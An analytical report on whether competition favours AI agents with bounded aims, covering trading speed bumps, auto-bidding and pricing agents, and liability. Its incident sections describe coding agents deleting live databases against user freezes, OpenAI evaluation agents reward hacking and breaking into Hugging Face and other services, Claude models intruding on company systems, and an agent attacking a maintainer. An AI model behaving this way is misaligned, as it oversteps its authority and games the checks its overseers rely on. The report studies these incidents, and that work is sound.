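Speed bumps are short delays that an exchange imposes on incoming orders. A delay that applies equally to every message doesn't change which one arrives first. To protect a market maker, the exchange must delay orders to buy or sell without delaying cancellations, or update certain quotes itself during the delay. The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed a speed bump in 2016, but withdrew it after opposition from larger exchanges and high-frequency firms. Aquilina and colleagues point out that those who profit from the race for speed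 have a strong incentive to preserve the current system.

Small delays can be more effective than fines at stopping an exploit. *Inside the TCP Packet Splitting Exploit* (Bawa, 2026) describes firms that sent part of an order to CME in advance, so that less remained to be sent when the market moved. Confirmed fines came to at least $145,000, which is little for a successful trading firm. A penalty delay of three microseconds ended the practice by removing its advantage.

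AI developers control similar rules in their own tests. If a benchmark gives the whole reward to the first agent to finish, it selects for speed even when speed has no value to users. If it compares the quality of all answers submitted within an hour, an agent is not penalised for spending ten minutes of that hour checking its work. Neither rule favours an agent that stops at a target unless the score also stops rising there.

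### Which agent markets work this way

In high-frequency trading, rivals want exactly the same thing, coming second is worth nothing, and the result is known almost immediately. These three conditions rarely occur together. Some markets for AI agents meet all three, but many of the largest probably don't.

| Market | Do rivals want the same thing? | What is second place worth? | When is the result clear? |
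|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents trading shares or cryptocurrency** | Yes | Nothing, if the opportunity is gone | Within seconds |
| **Agents on a platform that pays only the first correct answer** | Yes | Nothing | Within minutes or hours |
| **Hospital purchasing in an ordinary year** | Rarely | Almost the full saving | After months, or years for rare shortages |
| **Coding assistants** | Rarely; each customer has different software | A sale to another customer | Within hours for tests, months for maintenance |

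The evidence from trading therefore applies best to agents that use their owners' money to compete for short-lived opportunities. Among such agents, one that stops at a target gives up income that a rival can collect and reinvest. The evidence applies poorly to the ten-percent agent, which can satisfy its hospital every year without acting faster than a rival.

A limited aim need not slow an agent down in a race. Suppose a syringe factory closes and fifty hospitals' agents try to buy the last pallet. If the agent with the 10 percent target has also been told to keep the stockroom full, it can place its order as quickly as a cost minimizer can. It would be at a disadvantage if its developer made it wait an hour for a manager's approval, but that is a limit on its conduct, not its aim. A developer whose customers kept losing such races would have good reason to remove the approval step, and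 could do so without changing the 10 percent target.

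## Selection among bidding and pricing algorithms

Software also does much of the bidding in online advertising auctions. Unlike high-frequency trading algorithms, many of these bidders have a target that the customer sets. The target limits only the average cost of a sale, and the algorithm still buys as many sales as it can, so the large commercial success of these products is less of a success for bounded aims than it appears.

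### What a target-based bidder maximizes

When somebody searches for "physiotherapist near me", the search engine auctions the advertising space on the results page. The highest bidder pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Advertisers traditionally set a bid for each group of keywords. With automated bidding, they state a goal and some limits, and software uses its predictions of clicks and sales to set a bid for every search.

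Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024) describe the main auto-bidding products in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*. One lets advertisers set a target cost per acquisition, the average amount they will pay for a sale or booking. Another lets them set a target return on ad spend, which also accounts for how much each sale is worth. Advertisers can add a budget to either.

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, set out the problem such an agent solves. For each auction *j*, let *v*ⱼ be the expected number of bookings, *p*ⱼ the price, and *x*ⱼ either 1 (the agent wins) or 0. With a budget *B* and a target *T*, the agent must

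maximize Σ *x*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

subject to Σ *x*ⱼ*p*ⱼ ≤ *B* and Σ *x*ⱼ*p*ⱼ ≤ *T* Σ *x*ⱼ*v*ⱼ.

The two constraints limit total spending and the average cost of a booking. Nothing limits the number of bookings.

Suppose a clinic sets a target average cost of €50 per booking and could buy ten bookings at €20 each, ten at €40 and ten at €80. The agent buys all thirty, because their average cost is €46.67. If a booking is worth €60 to the clinic, it loses €200 on the last ten. In a second-price auction, the agent's best bid per expected booking is *T* + 1/α, where *T* is the target and α is the number of extra bookings that one more euro of permitted spending would bring. This bid is always above the target because the agent uses its savings on cheap bookings to buy expensive ones, whereas the ten-percent purchasing agent would have stopped.

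A budget comes closer to a bounded aim, since the agent stops bidding when the money runs out. But a standard budget algorithm lowers its bids when it is spending too fast and raises them when spending too slowly, so it tends to spend the whole budget. In this respect a budget resembles a trading firm's position limit.

Published descriptions of how widely advertisers use these products are vague. Aggarwal and colleagues, who work at Google, report "strong adoption", and *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) calls automated bidding the standard in online advertising, but neither gives a share of advertisers or spending. Even a high share would show only that customers like to limit their costs, not that they accept an agent that stops while more sales are available within those limits.

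### When every advertiser uses one

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta also proved that if all advertisers use such agents in a second-price auction, the agents can reach an equilibrium. Their total value there is at least half of what a central planner could achieve, and in the worst case it is about half.

An example shows how so much value can be lost. Clinics A and B each aim to pay an average of at most €50 per booking. A gets 100 free bookings from searches that no rival bids on, so it could spend €5,000 and still meet its target. A second group of searches would bring A one booking or B 100, so B can pay at most €5,000 for the group. A's agent can bid more than that and win the group for €5,000, because its 101 bookings would still average €49.50 each. A then spends €5,000 on one extra booking, and the two clinics get 101 bookings in total instead of 200.

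An agent told to find 100 bookings and stop would have left the second group to B. Its owner would have had €5,000 more and one fewer booking. Competition would eliminate that agent only if advertisers chose between products by counting bookings within the target. Advertisers who compared profit would prefer it.

Budgets can prevent larger losses of this kind. Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, found that the guarantee of one half still holds in any pure equilibrium when advertisers declare budgets strategically. If they can declare only a value per click or a target return, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers.

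### Which learning rules rivals can exploit

Bidding agents often have to learn what to bid. Many use "no-regret" algorithms, which do about as well in the long run as the best single fixed action would have done. A common type, the "mean-based" learner, can still be exploited because it almost always picks whichever action has the best record so far. An opponent who knows this can build up an action's record and then make that action expensive.

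*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example, converted here to euros, in which a learning algorithm bids for the buyer. In each round, the item is worth €25 to the buyer with probability ½, and €50 or €100 with probability ¼ each. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of €25 a round. The seller can earn more by giving the item away to high bidders during the first half of the game and charging them €100 during the second half. When the item is worth €50, the algorithm gains €50 a round in the first half and loses €50 a round in the second, so its total gain from high bids stays positive until the end. When the item is worth €25, the algorithm stops bidding high two-thirds of the way through. This schedule earns the seller €33 a round, and a more elaborate one would earn nearly €50, the item's average value.

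A simple limit on conduct, never bidding more than the item is worth, greatly reduces the learner's loss. The seller in this example can then earn at most about €29 a round. Braverman and colleagues designed a better learning rule, under which the learner also checks whether it would have done better by acting as if the item were worth less to it. Against a learner using this rule, the seller can do no better than charge a fixed price.

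In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019), Deng, Schneider and Sivan extended the analysis to other two-player games. Under mild assumptions, a no-regret learner's opponent can secure at least what it would earn by publicly committing to a strategy first. It can sometimes earn more against a mean-based learner with three or more actions, but not against a "no-swap-regret" learner, which would not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Computing the best way to exploit a learner can be very hard, according to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), but a seller can profit from a free trial followed by a high price without computing the best strategy.

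These results indicate that competition can also select for agents that are hard to exploit. The exploited buyer's aim was not bounded, yet it lost money because its opponent could predict its behavior. A rival that replaced it might be more difficult to fool without optimizing any harder.

Advertisers may choose target-based agents to protect themselves from the platform. Aggarwal and colleagues' survey describes a model by Andres Perlroth and Aranyak Mehta in which the platform can change the auction's rules after it sees the bids, for example by raising the minimum price. In this model, a profit-maximizing advertiser prefers a target-based agent to one that bids according to the marginal value of each sale. The platform also has reason to keep offering the target-based agent, because without it advertisers would lower their bids so much that the platform would earn less.

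### Giving one's own agent a false objective

An advertiser can also gain by misstating its limits to its own agent. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) gives an example with two advertisers and four groups of searches sold in second-price auctions.

| Value of each group | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advertiser A** | €2.10 | €40 | €30 | €20 |
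| **Advertiser B** | €1 | €20 | €25 | €100 |

A has a budget of €20 and B has €49. Each agent bids the same percentage of value on every group, up to 100 percent. If A declares its real budget, the agents can settle with A's agent bidding 70 percent and B's bidding 91 percent. A then wins groups 1 and 2, worth €42.10, for €19.11.

If A declares only €10, that division isn't stable. A could afford both groups only if B's agent bid less than half of their value. For B still to win group 3, A's agent would have to bid so low that B could afford group 2 as well. The only stable outcome is for A's agent to bid full value and B's about 22 percent. A then wins the first three groups, worth €72.10, for €10. B can't take group 3 back, because groups 3 and 4 together would cost it €50, which is €1 over its budget.

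Declaring €20 can lead to either the good or the bad outcome for A, while declaring €10 rules out the bad one. Alimohammadi and colleagues show that neither first-price nor second-price auctions guarantee that advertisers do best by declaring their true limits. They also find that advertisers have less reason to misstate their limits when they compete intensely for every search.

In other auctions, advertisers can profit by exaggerating a click's value to their bidding agents. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) simulates repeated second-price auctions between two learning agents. Suppose a click is worth €4 to one advertiser and €5 to its rival. If both report their true values to their agents, the first advertiser almost always loses. If it reports €10 instead, its agent almost always wins and pays about €2.70 on average, a profit of €1.30 per click. The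 price is low because the rival's agent loses whatever it bids, so it never learns to concentrate its bids near €5. In first-price auctions with similar agents, advertisers have no reason to misreport their values.

In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan find the same incentive in a market where two firms choose how much to produce. A firm that understates its costs to its own agent earns 12.5 percent more, because the rival's agent produces less, as in strategic delegation. In the equilibrium where both firms understate their costs, each earns 28 percent less than if both were honest. Across these examples, the most profitable stated aim is sometimes tighter than the real one and sometimes more aggressive. Selection on profit would therefore neither consistently favour bounded aims nor eliminate them, and the aim a user enters is poor evidence of what the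 user wants.

### Pricing agents that hold back from undercutting

Learning agents can come to cooperate without being programmed to. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) describes tacit collusion in second-price auctions, where bidding agents pay the auctioneer less than honest bidders would. When sellers' pricing agents cooperate, as in the cartels on Vending-Bench, customers pay more.

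Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, using a simulated market for identical goods where the cheaper seller makes every sale and tied sellers split them. Ordinary learning algorithms mostly drove prices down to near cost, although some pairs needed millions of rounds. The researchers then had language models choose prices in two main set-ups. The summary-based agent received a summary of its own results but not its rival's prices, and chose a new range of prices every 25 rounds. The price-history agent received the individual prices from recent rounds, including its rival's, and set one price per round.

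The summary-based agent earned 71 to 72 percent of the two sellers' total profit against each of four ordinary algorithms over 2,000 rounds. It did so mainly by undercutting rivals that were still learning. The result is weak evidence about longer contests, in which those rivals would have had time to adapt. The price-history agent also beat a slow learner in one run, but it lost to some algorithms that used its visible prices. One of them priced just below the agent's high price and earned 71 percent of the profit.

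Two summary-based agents undercut each other until customers kept 95 percent of the available gains from trade, while two price-history agents kept prices high and left customers only 15 percent. The information agents could see mattered more than how strongly they pursued long-run profit. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that explicitly optimizes cumulative reward, still moved towards competitive prices against most opponents. In a related market with differentiated products, hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level.

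In one 300-round game, a price-history agent held the highest allowed price throughout the last 100 rounds. Its rival, also a language model, matched that price two-thirds of the time and otherwise charged slightly less, taking every sale when it did. Their combined profit was close to the monopoly level, and the rival earned 66 percent of it. The restrained agent still earned far more than either seller does in a price war, so its owner might keep it. A company choosing between the two agents would pick the undercutter, but if every company did, the high price that made undercutting profitable might disappear. This was a single run, so the shares are only illustrative.

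The price-history agent avoids undercutting so that prices stay high later, even though it loses sales now. Its aim is not bounded, since it would presumably charge even more if customers would pay it. A bounded pricing agent might accept a fixed margin instead. Suppose an item costs €10 and customers will pay up to €36. An agent that aims only for a €2 margin would charge €12 and take every sale from any seller that charges more. Customers would benefit from the lower price, but the agent would do well only in a market that selected on sales, and badly in one that selected on profit per item.

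Restraint that raises prices may also attract scrutiny from competition authorities. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, but argue that auditors need to examine the whole deployed system, including the information an agent receives. An agent's written reasoning may not show how it behaves, and average prices don't either, since a steady high price and a cycle of undercutting can produce the same average.

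### Who picks the algorithm and what they can see

No single chooser decides which bidding and pricing algorithms spread, and each sees a different part of the results.

| | Chooses | Can observe | Usually can't observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advertiser** | The target, the budget and sometimes an outside bidding agent | Spending, sales and average cost | How the platform sets minimum prices, or what each extra sale cost |
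| **Platform** | The auction rules and often the bidding agent | Every bid, and its own predictions of clicks and sales | How much profit a sale brings the advertiser |
| **Seller** | The pricing model, its instructions and the information it receives | Its own profit and often rivals' posted prices | Whether a rival's high price is deliberate restraint or slow learning |

A platform that supplies the bidding agent also earns money from the auction, so it has a commercial reason to offer an agent that turns savings into more purchases and little reason to offer one that stops buying. Kolumbus and Nisan expect outside companies to sell better agents if a platform's own agent serves the auctioneer instead of the advertiser. This competition helps advertisers only if they notice the problem, which the usual report of average cost per booking can hide.

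An advertiser can find out some of this by experiment. If the clinic with the €50 target lowered it to €30 for a month, it would get 20 bookings for €600 instead of 30 for €1,400. Unless rivals' agents had changed their bids in the meantime, the clinic would know that the extra ten bookings had cost an average of €80 each. If it earns €60 from a booking, it would have good reason to keep the lower target.

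## Losses caused by aggressive automated agents and who pays for them

A clinic whose bidding agent overpays for its last ten bookings loses a little money every month, but other automated systems have lost their owners hundreds of millions of dollars in less than an hour. If aggressive agents sometimes cause losses that large, and the companies that deployed them pay for those losses, bounded designs could be worth buying even though they perform worse day to day.

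Suppose relying on one syringe supplier adds a 2 percent chance each year of a shortage that does €6 million of damage. The expected damage is €120,000 a year, which is more than the extra €80,000 that the cost minimizer saves. A hospital that paid for all the damage would do better with the ten-percent agent. But if a liability insurer pays €2 million of the €6 million, and injured patients bear another €1 million without compensation, the hospital's own expected loss is only €60,000 a year, and it does better with the cost minimizer.

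An accident supports the case for bounded designs only if the agent's pursuit of its objective caused the accident, since ordinary bugs can occur in any design. The loss also has to lead buyers or developers to choose more limited agents, which they may not do if someone else paid for it.

### Two trading disasters that began with limited targets

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the program relied on a counter to stop it once an order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003, moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software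 on only seven of the program's eight servers. The first orders of 1 August reactivated the old function on the eighth server, with no counter to stop it.

That server kept trading for orders it had already filled. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

This was a bug in a system with a limited target. A system that stops when an order is complete needs an accurate count of what it has done. Likewise, the ten-percent agent would keep cutting costs if the hospital's accounts stopped recording its savings. A second limit, of $2 million on the account that collected the unwanted shares, could have contained the damage, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the orders.

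Knight bore most of the loss, although some other traders got worse prices because of its trades. It also paid a $12 million fine, which Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million* identifies as the first penalty under the market access rule. The fine added less than 3 percent to the cost of the accident. Eleven months after the accident, and before the fine, Knight's parent company merged with GETCO, a high-frequency trading firm. The company's losses in the market were quick and severe, but there is no sign that the market favoured less ambitious algorithms.

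The flash crash of 6 May 2010 also began with a limited target, according to a joint report published that September by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. A mutual fund company used an algorithm to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set it to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. Prices fell by more than 5 percent in under five minutes, until an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

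The selling algorithm worked as designed. Its instructions limited how much it sold but not how cheaply, so it could meet its target in a way that hurt others in the market. Exchanges later cancelled trades at prices more than 60 percent away from their earlier levels, but an investor who had sold at half price had to accept the loss. Regulators responded by introducing automatic trading pauses for individual shares, which limit the damage an algorithm can do but don't change its aim.

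### Coding agents that deleted databases

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, which hosted the data, gives its account of the accident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. It was trying to fix an unrelated problem, treated deletion as a reasonable step, and used an access token it found on a developer's computer. The token gave it far more access than the work required. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs) reports that the model later wrote that it had guessed and skipped verification.

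Whether this counts as overreaching optimization is debatable. The agent went well beyond its task, but that task, fixing one fault, was already limited. A bounded aim therefore might not have prevented the deletion, though restricting the actions the agent could take would have. Railway recovered the data, but OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that also disrupted PocketOS's customers, rental companies that hadn't chosen the agent and may not have known about it.

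Amazon disputes the cause of a similar accident in December 2025, when engineers at its cloud business let its coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blames a misconfigured access role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool. It also says the event affected one cost-tracking service in one region and prompted no customer inquiries. Both accounts could be accurate, since the excessive permissions made the deletion possible, but a more cautious agent might still have looked for a smaller change.

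*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, describes a coding agent on the Replit platform that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, even though the user had imposed a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction several times. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, according to an incident report cited in *SNARE* (2026).

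Some deletions look more like carelessness than ambition. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that in November 2026, an agent with the modest aim of renumbering pages deleted a year of lecture notes.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The clearest example of overreaching optimization is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion partly to reward hacking and partly to the agents' persistence with tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

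Most of the agents had already gotten the correct answers by cheating. They continued because they believed the grader would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the intrusion didn't raise the agents' scores.

Each task was pass or fail, which sets no limit on effort even though the target looks limited. The same is true for a purchasing agent scored only on reaching 10 percent. Even an agent that accepted a 95 percent chance of passing might have carried on, because these agents expected the grader to reject them. A limit on effort would probably have helped more. OpenAI found that the agents driving the incident used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning, and that some tried riskier strategies as they used more.

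Several parties bore the costs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company hired outside forensic specialists and advised users to replace their access tokens. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also breached four other services. OpenAI spent 3 million hours of graphics-processor time on its investigation. Experts valued that time at $4 million to $15 million, though OpenAI may have diverted the computing power from its existing research budget. OpenAI may have lost more from delays. It paused some training, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

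OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for recognizing a broken or impossible task and asking for clarification or stopping safely. Of the responses to these accidents, this comes closest to a developer choosing a more bounded agent. However, it rewards stopping when a task can't be done properly, not when a result is good enough. A purchasing agent trained this way might report that a 40 percent saving was impossible, but it would have no reason to stop at 10 percent if 20 were available.

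Anthropic found four smaller incidents in its own tests. Because of a configuration error, Claude models that were told they had no internet access could reach real companies' systems, and they broke into some. Anthropic attributes this partly to "recklessness", a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. In a simulation based on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Developers can evidently make agents less reckless without giving them a limited target, although 30 percent is still a high rate.

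### What companies changed afterwards

After most of these accidents, companies restricted what agents could do but did not change the agents' aims. Railway's *Undoable deletes* (2026) announced that customers could reverse certain deletions for 48 hours, including those made by an agent. Railway also has a file-deletion command that does not run when an AI agent invokes it. *Alignment by Socialization* argues for hard prohibitions like this where a single violation can end a deployment. Amazon began requiring engineers to get a second person's review before changing live systems.

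These precautions reduce an agent's performance less than a bounded aim would. A 48-hour delay before data disappears has almost no effect on performance, and it protects against careless agents as well as ambitious ones. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software of the public ChatGPT product. A company that has to pay for accidents will usually try measures like these before it accepts an agent that does less work.

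But one company's fix may not reach the next. The Replit, Kiro and PocketOS deletions happened within ten months, and in all three an agent could destroy a live system. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that another agent wiped a finished television season from a production server in October 2026. If companies learn only from their own accidents, aggressive agents will keep causing losses for longer, and more restrained competitors will have longer to benefit.

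There is much less evidence that customers changed what they bought. According to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon reported strong customer growth for Kiro after the December outage. Amazon also wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding every week. Amazon's own growth figures can't show how many customers would have bought Kiro without the outage, but they give no sign that customers pulled back.

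### How losses return to whoever deployed the agent

Legal responsibility for an autonomous agent's actions will probably stay with the organizations that develop, deploy or control it, according to Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026). In the hospital example, that could mean the developer, the hospital or both. If their contract makes the hospital bear the whole loss, the developer has a reason to limit its agents only when hospitals ask for limits.

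Outsiders have even less influence over the design. Hugging Face couldn't have avoided the intrusion by buying a more restrained agent, because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, chose not to sue, as TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports. Instead, he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of the agents' activity. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

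A person harmed by an agent may have no practical way to recover the loss. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a free software library, after he rejected its proposed code. His loss would never appear in the accounts of whoever ran the agent.

Insurance can weaken the case for bounded designs by spreading an aggressive agent's losses across all policyholders. Insurers are now withdrawing some of that protection. Since January 2026, they have been able to write general liability policies with a standard clause that excludes injury and property damage arising from generative AI. The clause's definition of generative AI covers any trained model that produces text or code, as Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*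 explains. By July, more insurers were asking state regulators to allow such exclusions, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

An exclusion can change which agent is cheaper. In the syringe example, the insurer would no longer pay its €2 million, so the hospital would bear €5 million of the damage. Its expected loss would rise from €60,000 to €100,000 a year, and the ten-percent agent would become the better buy by €20,000. However, Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) points out that cyber or property insurance may still cover business interruptions caused by AI.

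The exclusions also apply equally to every generative AI system, so a hospital would have to estimate for itself how much safer the ten-percent agent was. If an insurer charged less for bounded agents, the hospital could see the difference in the price. Fenwick, a law firm, finds that insurers more often define AI coverage through exclusions than by explicitly offering it.

Fines matter most when the loss falls on outsiders. Knight's own $460 million loss would have given it reason to fix its software even without the SEC's penalty, but a company whose agent damages someone else's systems may lose little money unless a regulator or court makes it pay.

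The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that Anthropic thought the inquiry might bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. These changes could include tighter limits on what agents do, but a consumer protection case could also lead to more accurate advertising without changing any agent's aim.

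### Why rare losses select weakly

Most buyers of a risky agent never see it fail. If each hospital's supplier fails independently, 94 percent of the hospitals using the cost minimizer will finish a three-year contract without a shortage (0.98³). Each will have saved an extra €240,000, and its purchasing director will probably recommend the product. A survey of current customers would miss any hospital that closed after a shortage. Even if losses are frequent enough to favour bounded designs in the long run, the evidence buyers see may favour the cost minimizer for years.

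Incident reports have the opposite bias, because they record the losses that aggressive agents cause but almost none of the gains that restrained agents miss. An agent that deletes a database makes the news, but no registry lists the agent that stopped after saving 10 percent when it could safely have saved 18.

A collection of accidents can't show how often agents fail, because it doesn't count the sessions without accidents. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examines 547 incidents involving coding assistants and rates 326 of them as high or critical in severity. About 31 percent involved data loss, and 48 incidents caused direct financial loss. The incident rate would be about one in 18,000 if these came from 10 million coding sessions, and one in 1.8 million if they came from a billion. The proportion of severe cases is probably too high, because people seldom report trivial mistakes.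 *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The two totals differ partly because their compilers looked for different things.

The companies involved may also dispute whether AI caused an incident. According to press reports summarized by Fortune (2026), internal Amazon documents first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon maintains that only one of those incidents involved AI tools and that AI didn't cause it.

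Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for intrusions and found none as serious as the four it already knew about. The transcripts came mostly from training and testing, so they don't show how often customers' agents cause intrusions. An earlier search had also missed one of the four.

Controlled tests can measure how often agents exceed their tasks. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5 percent of runs on file-management tasks. The same model behaved very differently depending on the software that connected it to its tools, so the results can't be used to rank models. They also don't show how often an unwanted change would have cost anyone money.

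Comparing the losses from bounded agents and maximizers requires knowing how many of each were in use, how often each caused a loss and how large the losses were. Insurers normally collect such figures, because they track both the policies they sell and the claims they pay. An insurer that excludes AI losses has less reason to collect them.

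## Market concentration and the pressure on AI developers

A developer can keep selling a bounded agent that earns it less than an unbounded one would for as long as it can afford the lost income. How long it can do so depends partly on how many competitors it has and how close behind they are.

Suppose a developer takes in €100 million a year. It spends €40 million running its models, which varies with sales, and a fixed €30 million on training and staff, leaving €30 million in profit. Each euro of lost sales reduces its profit by 60 cents, so if offering only bounded agents drove customers away, it could lose half its sales before making a loss. Then a rival catches up, and the developer raises its fixed spending to €54 million to stay ahead. Its profit falls to €6 million, and it can now lose only a tenth of its sales before making a loss.

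A market with few sellers can therefore make restraint easier or harder. A company far ahead of its rivals can fund restraint from its high margins, but when two or three companies are almost level, each may spend its margin on keeping up, and a customer who leaves one goes straight to another.

The largest AI developers look like close rivals. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) estimate that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026, which put it ahead. But Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, when its revenue was $17 billion, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed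 and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company also returned to an operating loss that quarter, which leaves it with no operating profit to give up.

### How concentrated the market is

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all sellers' percentage market shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly, 2,500 for four equal firms and close to zero for very many small ones. The table uses annualized revenue estimates for September 2026 from the research group Epoch AI, as reported in 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*.

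| Company | Annualized revenue | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | $65 billion | 56.0% | 3,140 |
| **OpenAI** | $40 billion | 34.5% | 1,189 |
| **ByteDance** | $4 billion | 3.4% | 12 |
| **Alibaba** | $2.4 billion | 2.1% | 4 |
| **Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax** | $4.6 billion in total | 4.0% in total | 4 in total |
| **All eight** | $116 billion | 100% | about 4,350 |

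An index of 4,350 is equivalent to a market of 2.3 equal-sized firms. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. But the estimates leave out Google, xAI, Microsoft and Meta, so the true figure is probably lower. If Google alone earned $40 billion from comparable products, the index would fall to about 3,060.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, uses different data and puts the index for language-model services at 2,086, down from 4,558 three years earlier. The ranking also depends on whether one compares developers by income or by number of users. Anthropic earns more than OpenAI, but a Pew survey described by Hutchinson (2026) in *ChatGPT is the most popular AI tool for people in the US* found that Americans use OpenAI's ChatGPT more than any other AI tool.

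The index measures how unevenly sales are spread among companies, but it doesn't measure how hard they compete. Two firms that have just swapped market shares can have the same index as two whose shares haven't changed in a decade.

### Costs that favour a few large developers

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find fierce competition among the leading developers, but also economic forces that may eventually reduce their number. One is the high fixed cost of pre-training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of text. If pre-training costs €10 billion, a developer with 100 million customers must recover €100 from each, while one with 10 million must recover €1,000. In the extreme case, the result is a natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everybody more cheaply than two could. They add that developers' dependence on computing power, proprietary data and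 specialized staff also favours large companies.

They worry about market tipping, in which a lead reinforces itself until one company has nearly all the customers. They also examine vertical integration, in which developers combine with their suppliers or with the makers of products that use their models. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes a report that much of Anthropic's computing power depends on suppliers that are both its customers and its competitors.

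A developer risks more by limiting its agents' aims when the market may tip toward a single company. In a stable market, a developer that gives up 5 percent of its sales loses only those sales. In a market about to tip, the same loss could decide which company survives, so the pressure to abandon bounded designs would be strongest shortly before competition ended. The winner could then give its agents whatever aims it liked, because customers would have no alternative. That freedom would help bounded designs only if the winner wanted them, and it might have spent years selling maximizers to win the market.

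### How fast customers move

The best public evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives app developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) tracked its usage through 2025 in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Anthropic's share peaked at 50 percent early in the year, Google's reached just above 40 percent by midyear, and xAI took business from both after it released a coding model in August. The ten most-used models in December handled about 60 percent of usage, and none had been on the market in February.

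Much of this movement was between versions of the same product. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as the new model gained, while usage of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. If a developer removed the 10 percent limit from the next version of its purchasing agent, many hospitals might move to it without comparing bounded and unbounded agents. Some would stay with the old version, as many Claude 3.7 users did after Claude 4 came out.

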